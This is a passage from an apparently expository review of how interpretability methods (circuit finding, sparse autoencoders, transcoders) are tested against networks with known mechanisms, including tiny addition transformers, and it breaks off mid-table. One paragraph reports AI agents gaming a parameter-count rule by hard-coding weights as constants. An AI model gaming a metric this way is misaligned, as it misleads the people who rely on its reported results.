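Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main networks, using the same kind of score as the 2023 tests. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing when subnetwork probing chose whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly picked ACDC score is higher than a randomly picked score from that method about 74% of the time. The 2023 study found no clear difference between the two.

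Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Subnetwork probing picks components, but the score is based on edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted every edge between two chosen components as chosen. A version that picks edges directly scored much closer to ACDC.

ACDC scored higher than plain attribution patching about 91% of the time, whereas on human-found circuits the plain version had mostly done better than ACDC. With integrated gradients, attribution patching was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

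Gupta and colleagues looked for a reason and found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they made no errors. When a network's loss is already as low as it can go, a small change barely affects it, so a method that relies on gradients gets little information from them. Syed and colleagues had described an extreme case. If the measure is the distance between the patched model's predictions and the original model's, it starts at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero.

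### Are semi-synthetic networks more realistic?

To check whether their networks with known circuits were realistic, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on some of the same tasks, without prescribing a mechanism. They ran ACDC on all the networks at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they replaced the outputs of the components ACDC rejected with their averages and measured the network's accuracy. If ACDC works similarly on two networks, accuracy should rise and fall at similar thresholds in both.

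Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks was 0.80 for the semi-synthetic networks and 0.57 for the Tracr ones, so ACDC's behavior on the semi-synthetic networks was more like its behavior on ordinary ones. The semi-synthetic networks' weights were also much closer to ordinary weights than Tracr's are.

Five tasks and one method are limited evidence. Networks trained without the strictness loss had a higher correlation, 0.86, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. Strictness may plausibly make networks less realistic, because ordinary training does not prevent components outside the circuit from affecting the output. The ordinary networks in this comparison were also tiny and did only one task each, so the result does not show that semi-synthetic networks resemble language models.

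### Later benchmarks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, included a semi-synthetic network alongside four language models, the largest being Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It tested circuit-finding methods on indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

Nobody knows the true circuits in the language models, so Mueller and colleagues measured how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the contrasting input. A circuit's faithfulness score is

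f = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 3, then f is 0.75. The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes and averages the distance from 1, so 0 is the best result. For the semi-synthetic network, where the right edges are known, it uses the same kind of edge score as the earlier tests. The results for indirect object identification include these:

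| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
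| Integrated gradients along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results may have suffered because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which can give misleading results when edges work together. For example, if two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless.

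Information flow routes involves no intervention and only checks whether one component's output resembles the next one's input. It tied with integrated gradients along the inputs on the known circuit but scored far worse on both language models, so a good score on the known circuit did not guarantee a good score elsewhere.

The choice of ablation mattered again. On GPT-2 Small, swapping activations gave a much better result than replacing them with averages (0.03 against 0.29, where lower is better). Mueller and colleagues had expected this, because the benchmark also swaps activations when it scores a circuit, which favors methods that do the same. Scoring against a known circuit needs no ablation, and averages did slightly better on the one network scored this way. That small gap could be chance, but it suggests that some of swapping's lead on language models comes from searching with the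 same ablation that the scoring uses.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also warn that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. They credit the finding to a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues. Because of this problem, their software runs six different checks on each circuit instead of giving a single score.

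Circuit-finding results on the language models have kept improving. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. One team combined the scores of several methods. Another dropped edges whose effect changed from positive to negative between samples of the data. Both teams did well, but not in every case. The second team's method was among the best on most tasks it entered, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama, scoring 0.45 against 0.09, where lower is better.

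None of the new entries has a score for the known circuit, so the competition shows only that the methods got better at reproducing behaviour. One of its two measures gives circuits higher scores the more strongly they favour the right answer, even if they no longer closely match the full model. The winning entry for GPT-2 Small averaged 2.43 on this measure, where 1 would equal the full model. Scoring so far above the model may be useful for finding components that help with a task, but it is a poor sign that the circuits explain what the model does.

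### Does a failure count for more than a success?

Gupta and colleagues call their networks a "worst-case analysis". They argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in a tiny network with one task will not give faithful results on the best language models. Jonas and Kording reason the same way about processors and brains. Under this argument, as under Lindner and colleagues' "minimum bar" for Tracr networks, a method's failure counts for much more than its success.

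The evidence on successes fits this well. ACDC with zeros was perfect on both Tracr networks and then scored 0.539 on indirect object identification.

Failure on a known circuit is weaker evidence against a method than it may seem, because some methods that failed there did well on other networks. ACDC with swapped activations failed on Tracr's list reversal but did well on all three trained networks. Plain attribution patching did badly on the semi-synthetic networks of 2024 but came close to the best methods on several language models. Exact patching did worse than random guessing on the known circuit but was the best method on GPT-2 Small.

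These reversals do not rule out flaws in the methods, because the tests on trained networks are less reliable. These tests compare a circuit either with one that people found or with the model's behaviour, and a wrong explanation can pass both. A method that failed on a known circuit may also be wrong about GPT-2 Small without anyone having noticed.

It helps to know why a method failed, because the failure is a serious warning if its cause also exists in language models. Exact patching misses edges that back each other up, and nothing about ordinary training rules them out. In any network, swapping activations between two inputs can find only the components that behave differently on them. Attribution patching relies on a linear estimate that was already poor on a trained transformer.

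If the cause exists only in the test network, we can infer little about language models from the failure. Lindner and colleagues allowed for this exception, in which a method depends on properties that only real models have. The tiny gradients are probably an example, because the semi-synthetic networks finished training with almost no error left to correct. That doesn't happen with language models, which never predict text perfectly.

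The choice of measure may have made this worse. For most tasks, Gupta and colleagues ran attribution patching on the networks' prediction loss, which is close to its minimum in a network that makes no errors. Mueller and colleagues used the difference between two answers' scores, which has no such minimum. On their known circuit, plain attribution patching did slightly better than integrated gradients along the inputs. This result comes from a single network, and other differences between the studies could explain it. Rerunning the 2024 comparison with the score difference would be an easy way to test whether the measure matters.

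Success on a test network is stronger evidence that a circuit-finding method works when the network is harder and the result does not depend on a convenient ablation. The strong results for integrated gradients on 16 semi-synthetic networks are therefore better evidence than a perfect score on two Tracr networks. But each of these test networks has only one algorithmic circuit, while a language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks. The tests do not show whether a method can find one circuit among many that overlap.

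## Testing feature-finding methods where the features are known

ACDC and similar circuit-finding methods search among a network's existing parts, such as attention heads and MLPs. In a large language model, each of these parts does many jobs, so researchers often begin by training a second network to break the model's activations down into features. But this second network can do well on its training objective without finding the features that the model uses. To check whether it has found them, researchers need a model whose features they already know.

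### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. If x is the list, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h is shorter than x. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between x and x′, giving more weight to important features. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

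One of these networks had 20 features and five numbers in h, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were often active, the network stored the five most important ones in separate directions and dropped the rest. When the features were active less often, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

Rarity matters because overlapping features interfere when they occur together. With three features stored 120 degrees apart in two dimensions and b set to zero, the network recovers any one of them correctly when it appears alone. But if the first two are present together, WᵀWx is (1/2, 1/2, −1) and the output is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the network recovers both at half strength.

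Researchers can measure superposition exactly in this toy model because they generate the features themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that this is impossible in a real model, where nobody knows the true features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If language models store features in overlapping directions, researchers need some way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the model and computes

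z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z is usually much longer than x, but nearly all its entries are zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z),

which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild x from only a few active features. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries of z. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the text that activates it. They have trained autoencoders on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

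Researchers hope that if a small set of directions rebuilds the activations well, those are the directions the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in language models, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, since getting a rare feature wrong adds little to the average error.

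When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while another autoencoder design, BatchTopK, closely matched only three. So the data contained enough information to find the features, at least in this simpler case, and good reconstruction was not enough to tell which autoencoder had found them.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Most of the features belong to 128 trees. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and siblings can't be active together. Some features are also correlated, and a few are far more common than the rest.

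The autoencoders in the benchmark have only 4,096 features, because autoencoders for language models probably have fewer features than the models do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each learned feature to the true one it most resembles, then treat the learned feature as a detector for the true one. The detector's F1 score, which is at most 1, combines the fraction of its detections that are correct and the fraction of the true feature's occurrences that it detects.

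Matryoshka, the best of the five designs, peaked at about 0.88, well short of 1. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information that the autoencoders missed.

One cause is that the autoencoder has too few learned features, so it can reduce its error by blending several true features into one learned feature, especially if they often occur together. Adjusting how many features are active at once does not solve the problem, because a higher number catches more true occurrences but also produces more false alarms.

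Another design, Matching Pursuit, picks features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the activations better than any other design, but its features were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the true features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved further while its features got worse. They conclude that this flexible procedure exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

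Autoencoders trained on language models show the same pattern. Matryoshka does well on tests of feature quality despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit does the reverse. We don't know whether accidental overlaps are the cause there too, because checking would require knowing the true features.

Synthetic features are also useful for checking the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures used to score autoencoders on language models and found that two should not be used. Both remove selected features and check whether this affects the intended concept. When they removed 500 features, both gave lower scores to autoencoders on a language model as training went on. One of the two, Spurious Correlation Removal, also tended to give better autoencoders lower scores on the synthetic data when it removed many features.

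### What synthetic features assume

The researchers generated the data for these synthetic tests so that features are directions that add together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as a best case for autoencoders, since a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. They conclude that the problem is with the autoencoders, not with the hypothesis that features are directions.

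The results show a problem with the autoencoders, but they cannot show that the hypothesis is true of language models. If a model arranged the days of the week around a circle, with no separate direction for each day, an autoencoder that scored perfectly on synthetic directions could still describe that model badly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear directions and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

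The best-case argument also assumes that real features are at least as hard to find as the synthetic ones. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how they depend on each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, but the billion is a guess.

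### Comparing autoencoders with random baselines

Researchers can still look for trouble in real models by asking whether an autoencoder does better than one that has learned very little. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of the weights held at or near random values. In one version the feature directions were frozen completely, in another the encoder was frozen, and in a third the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The headline results were:

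| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, one language model writes a description of a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. A successful edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while leaving its answer for the language spoken in Paris as French.

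The baselines were less random than they look from these numbers. The figures for reconstruction and editing come from the version whose directions could move during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can get 36% of its squared length from training, and the encoder was free to learn. The completely frozen versions explained only about 0.6 of the variation and were clearly worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They did not try the baselines on transcoders.

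In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many cases the interpretability scores were similar, although a random model has learned nothing. When the input for each token was replaced with fresh random noise, the scores fell to about chance.

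One explanation, Heap and colleagues suggest, is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. In the later layers, though, features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. So a high average score can come partly from the text, and researchers need to look separately for features that depend on what the model has learned.

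### A transcoder that memorises its data

Unlike an autoencoder, which is meant to describe what the activations contain, a transcoder is meant to describe what an MLP computes. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output using sparse features. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones, which is difficult to do through the MLP itself because of its nonlinearities.

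There is some evidence that transcoders find better directions than autoencoders. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested both on a language model built to have readable neurons. The transcoder's directions matched the neurons' output directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, against 0.465 for the autoencoder's. But a transcoder, unlike an autoencoder, can go wrong by producing the right output through a different mechanism from the model's.

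Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU units per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

The training inputs are mostly zeros, with the other values drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them finds the correct pairs of units almost exactly.

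Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. This repeated input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that adds

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. It fires on p and outputs p, which is correct, since the absolute value of 1 is 1. But the original network does not treat p as special. It handles the three numbers separately.

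The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose λ is 1, b is 2 and no other feature fires. On p the new feature outputs 1, 1, 1. If the first input drops to 0.9, the feature outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, while the original network outputs 0.9, 1, 1. Anyone relying on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

The cause is the pressure towards sparsity. A faithful transcoder needs three active features on p, while a transcoder that has memorised p needs only one. Memorisation requires both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and Olah found that their product determines whether memorising features form.

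Olah fixed the problem in this example by also penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original network. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left some other features slightly distorted. It may work less well in language models, because superposition probably adds small, irrelevant entries to the original network's Jacobian that a transcoder should not reproduce.

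Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for this kind of mismatch in real models. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a transcoder and the original MLP had a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons. The remaining features scored about 0.05 on their own.

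Retraining a transcoder from a different random start gave a similar result. With most settings, more than half of the features that appeared in both runs were copies of neurons. This suggests that many of the features that don't copy neurons depend on the random start, though some may still be useful. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

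Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check for memorised inputs, so their results do not show that repeated data caused the mismatch. By Olah's reasoning, some of the mismatch may also be harmless. But a similarity of 0.3 is hard to attribute to superposition alone without evidence, and language models' training text contains plenty of repetition.

### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

Similar features often appear in several layers in a row, which makes circuits long and repetitive. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature in one layer contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If aₖ is the list of active features in layer k, the predicted output of the MLP in layer l is

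ŷₗ = sum over all k ≤ l of Wₖ→ₗ aₖ.

A feature that persists through ten layers then needs to appear only once. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used these transcoders to study planning, multilingual processing and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

When researchers replace a model's MLPs with transcoders to study one prompt, they add error terms for whatever the transcoders miss (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). These terms make the output match the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the transcoders are faithful.

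Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the method on a hand-coded network. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

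The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. Likewise, if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The output i is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. Computing i takes two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer directly. The other four each detected that one of the pairs matched. The transcoder had in effect become a lookup table, whereas a transcoder trained separately for each layer found the two steps.

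The penalty favored the lookup table. Once a feature is active, writing to later layers adds little or nothing to the penalty. Some versions penalize the size of what a feature writes, but they measure all the layers together. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2, while four separate features, each writing to one layer with strength 1, would add up to 4.

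A transcoder can reproduce a model's results through a different mechanism. Olah considers this problem "somewhat bounded" for ordinary transcoders, since each one has to match the model's true state after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that matched in memory after every step would probably be the same program. The limit did not prevent the problem in the Boolean example, where the cross-layer transcoder matched the state after each layer but computed the second state from the original inputs instead of from the first layer's result.

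Readers of the study disagreed about how much this matters. One cared about unfaithful circuits only when they led to wrong predictions in new situations, and so wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder and the original network gave different answers. One of the researchers replied that two mechanisms could agree on every input and still be different, as with repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school. The researcher is right about what faithfulness means, but testing new inputs would make the result more useful. Even if the outputs always agreed, the transcoder would give wrong predictions about the effects of interventions. Removing the link between the two layers breaks the original network, and nothing in the transcoder's circuit suggests that it would.

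The toy network also makes shortcuts unusually easy, because a lookup table for 16 inputs is tiny. Lange and colleagues therefore looked for signs of skipped steps in real language models. On GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders trained for single layers had similar numbers of active features across layers.

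The researchers studied how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The circuit found with cross-layer transcoders looked like pure memorisation, while the single-layer transcoders also found general features for present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This supports the single-layer account but is not conclusive, since nobody knows the true circuit. Different groups also trained the two sets of transcoders, so some of the disagreement could come from differences in training.

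Later evidence is mixed. On Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues let a cross-layer transcoder distribute 360 active features among 36 layers. The number per layer was highest in the middle layers, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, and fell to 0.9 in the last. Layer 3 had 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, which fits the idea that reusing early features takes few extra active features. But the extreme concentration in the first layer did not appear. Counting active features cannot show whether a transcoder skips steps, so this is only a partial check.

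Shabalin and Piotrowski examined cross-layer transcoders for two small models and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They call this evidence preliminary.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or letting it write only to the next few layers. One reader had already tried a version of the first idea on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

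## Built and trained networks compared on the same task

Hand-built networks would be a good guide to trained ones if training usually produced the mechanism a person would write. Researchers have checked this on several small tasks. Training often finds a working solution, but it may store the same information differently from a hand-built network or use a different algorithm.

### Compressing a compiled network

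Lindner and colleagues gave gradient descent very little freedom, and it still changed how one of their Tracr networks worked. To shrink the residual stream from D numbers per position to d, they added a D × d matrix, W, which every layer used to read from the smaller stream and write to it. They trained only W and froze all the other weights. The loss was

error in the final output + sum over layers of ‖original layer's output − compressed layer's output‖²,

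so the compressed network paid a penalty for working differently, even when its answers were right.

The fraction network shrank from 14 dimensions to six with essentially no loss of accuracy. Because the researchers knew what all 14 slots meant, they could see what W did with each one. In a version with eight dimensions, the variables needed for the computation, such as "is x" and the running fraction, mostly had separate dimensions. The slots for the other letters disappeared. The position slots, only one of which is active at a time, had overlapping directions, much like the rare features in the toy models of superposition.

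The compressed sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the compiled network. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. In the list 7, 2, 5, the 7 belongs in position 2, counting from 0. The compiled network stores this position as (0, 0, 1), with one slot per position, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single number.

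The compressed network probably still finds each number's position and then moves it there, so the program remains a fair outline of what it does. But Tracr's labels no longer describe the network's activations exactly. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for departing from a program, so there is even less reason to expect a trained network to match one in detail.

### Ten-digit addition

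Addition allows a more direct comparison, because people have built some networks for it by hand and trained others under the same rules. Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to make the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. It began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train such a network. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644.

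An entry must use self-attention, write its answer one digit at a time, and get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The code around the network must be generic, so it cannot pair up digits or pass a carry from one step to the next. Contestants can choose the architecture and the order of the digits. Hand-coded and trained networks have separate leaderboards, and trained entries must use a learning algorithm that would work on other problems.

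*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-coded entry with 36 parameters that keeps a running total and reads the answer off from the left, without ever computing a carry. It gets the powers of ten from ALiBi, an attention scheme that lowers a position's score in proportion to its distance. If the score drops by log(10) per position, the softmax's exponential makes the attention weight fall by a factor of ten per position.

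At each step, the network divides what is left of the total by the current place value. It then picks the digit d for which d + 0.5 is closest to the result, and subtracts that digit's value from the total. For 58 + 69, the total is 127:

| Place | Left of total | Divided by place value | Closest d + 0.5 | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 127 | 1.27 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tens | 27 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2 |
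| Units | 7 | 7 | 6.5 or 7.5 | 7 |

The last place is always a tie, so the network has to round up there. At school, people add 8 and 9, write 7 and carry the 1, but here the total already includes the carry.

Attention gives an average instead of a total, so the network scales the candidate digits down by the same factor. It also needs double-precision numbers, because the total can have 11 decimal digits and 32-bit numbers hold only about seven. The network's author doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its huge output scores would probably make training unstable.

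Other hand-coded entries do detect carries. Two ReLU units are enough for that. If s is the sum of two digits and any incoming carry, then

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10).

When s is 17, this gives 8 − 7 = 1, and when s is 9 or less, it gives 0.

In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded network on the board had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained network, with 57 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a five-parameter network that an AI agent had designed in eight minutes for $1.05. Both networks got all 10,010 test sums right.

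### What the trained adder learned

MicroAdder reads and writes numbers with the units digit first. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains how an earlier, 67-parameter version works. Each digit is a point on an arc, with larger digits higher up. The attention head uses position alone to find the two digits to be added, then averages their points with roughly equal weight. The height of the average indicates the sum of the two digits, and two hidden units with opposing effects detect whether the sum has reached 10.

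That pair of units looks a lot like the two-ReLU step that a person might write. But some of the resemblance between MicroAdder and hand-coded networks is there by design. Zarechnev required the digits to lie on a circle, using the formula

point for digit d = A × (cos(start + d × stride), sin(start + d × stride)),

and training only chose the radius A, the starting angle and the spacing. Zarechnev also took the idea of rotating the attention queries relative to the keys from a hand-coded adder. Training had slightly more choice in an earlier version, which allowed an ellipse. It settled on a shape whose width and height differed by only 0.5%, and Zarechnev then fixed the shape as a circle.

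Using one matrix for three jobs cut the parameter count from 67 to 57. Zarechnev says this led training to a different carry mechanism. The larger network computes carries from the input digits, while the smaller one passes them along through the digits it has already written. This works because the written digits show whether there was a carry, as when the units digits are 8 and 9 and the network has written 7.

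If that is right, a small change to the architecture was enough to change the algorithm, with no effect on accuracy. But the introduction to the same write-up says the 57-parameter network looks ahead at the input digits, so the evidence is unclear. Changing a digit the network has already written and checking whether the next carry changes would help settle the question.

### Training that finds the carry

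MicroAdder learned by grokking, in which a network first memorises patterns and much later suddenly starts to generalise. For the first 20,000 steps or so, it got 50–70% of individual digits right but almost no complete sums. Within a few thousand more steps, it was getting over 90% of complete sums right.

At first, only about one training run in ten got that far. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are extremely rare among random sums, so random sums gave the network little training on them. Zarechnev was already making carry-heavy examples 30% of the data, but removed them whenever the network got more than 90% of digits right. This produced a loop in which accuracy fell without the extra examples, rose when they were restored, and fell again when they were removed.

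Zarechnev raised the share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule instead, regardless of accuracy. All three runs then succeeded. If the success rate were still one in ten, three successes in a row would happen only once in a thousand tries, so the new curriculum very likely helped. But three runs don't show that it always works, since a method that worked half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. Zarechnev also changed the share and the schedule together and used a network with 74 parameters instead of 75, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

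### What the parameter counts leave out

Zarechnev compared the 57-parameter trained network with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 parameters and concluded that training needed about 1.4 times as many. The ratio is 5.7 against the 10-parameter network and 11.4 against the five-parameter one. These ratios are a poor measure of how hard addition is to learn, because the networks differ in architecture and number format and the parameter counts depend heavily on the rules.

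The 36-parameter network has 95 non-zero weights. The count of 36 leaves out weights that only copy a value. *TinyAdder*, the code for this design, also includes a nine-parameter version and describes that version's heavy reuse of numbers as "pushing the rules".

AdderBoard counts each weight once, even if the network reuses it, and doesn't count fixed position encodings. MicroAdder's count of 57 parameters therefore excludes ten numbers, mostly zeros, that Zarechnev fixed before training. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes the rules of a rival contest that counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers.

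Ganesan's AI agents also exploited this ambiguity. In a later session, they reduced the count to one parameter in two and a half minutes by rewriting four weights as constants in the code. Ganesan then tightened the counting rule, which brought the count back to five.

The leaderboards show that very small transformers can add and that gradient descent can find a solution with only a few dozen adjustable numbers, but not whether the built and trained networks add in the same way.

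### Training on the steps as well as the answers

If training on answers alone leads to the wrong mechanism, researchers can also train the network on the intermediate steps. Using ALTA, Shaw and colleagues ran a program on each training input, recorded the value of every variable after each step, and trained a transformer to reproduce this record, called a trace.

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) summarizes the ALTA results on parity, one of the tasks used. ALTA's left-to-right program works on inputs of any length, but transformers trained only on the answers behaved as if they were adding up the 1s and then checking whether the total was odd.

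Adding up the 1s works, but it is hard to learn in a way that extends to longer inputs. Suppose no training example contains more than 20 ones. A network that looks up whether the total is odd or even never has to learn the entry for 21. The left-to-right program applies the same few rules at every position, so short examples can cover every rule.

Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any part of it would change its answers on that set. The program with an entry for 21 is not minimal for examples with at most 20 ones. They proved that if a program is not minimal, its compiled network contains weights that can take any value without affecting any training prediction, even when the training includes traces. In such cases the training data does not determine what the network will do on new inputs.

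Training on traces was enough to teach the intended algorithm in some experiments but not in others. Some failures came from the architecture, for example from how the network represented positions.

Saldyt and Kambhampati got less encouraging results with graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points in a graph. They compiled two standard algorithms into such networks. Breadth-first search explores all of a point's neighbours before going further, and Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths by repeatedly updating distances. They also trained networks on these two algorithms and on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. On graphs larger than those in training, the average scores were:

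| Algorithm | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The figures for training with traces include runs with slightly different settings, so the small differences may not mean much, but there is no sign that traces helped. Networks trained on traces reproduced only the early steps well, and their attention resembled the compiled networks' attention only at the start. More accurate networks were not consistently more faithful.

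Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training works best for algorithms that can run many steps at once, and depth-first search has to run them one at a time. Depth-first search did badly even when they simplified its traces, while breadth-first search still scored 92.9% when they stretched its traces into a long sequence. But two related algorithms are weak evidence for such a general claim.

Their measure of faithfulness also compares each trained network with one particular program, so a low score could mean that the network learned a different but equally valid algorithm. This seems quite possible for Bellman-Ford. The standard architecture has no natural way to add up distances as it goes, so Saldyt and Kambhampati modified it to make compilation easier. They think the trained networks may do some of that addition in the final layers, which turn the network's internal state into an answer.

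### Putting a compiled program into GPT-2

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto tried to teach compiled programs to an existing language model, GPT-2 Large. They used Tracr to compile three programs, one to check whether brackets balanced, one to count the letter x and one to add whole numbers. They then trained GPT-2 on each task with two further objectives. One required that a linear map could turn GPT-2's residual stream into the compiled network's, and the other kept GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones.

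The model could still have solved the task without using the injected variables. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto kept the part of the stream that held those variables and replaced the rest with values from a different example, so the model had to get the right answer from the injected part.

This worked well on familiar inputs. Accuracy was 99.9% for brackets, 99.2% for counting and 95.0% for addition, though ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three. Adding noise to the injected part also hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model was using it. Unfamiliar inputs gave very different results:

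| Test | Injected program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
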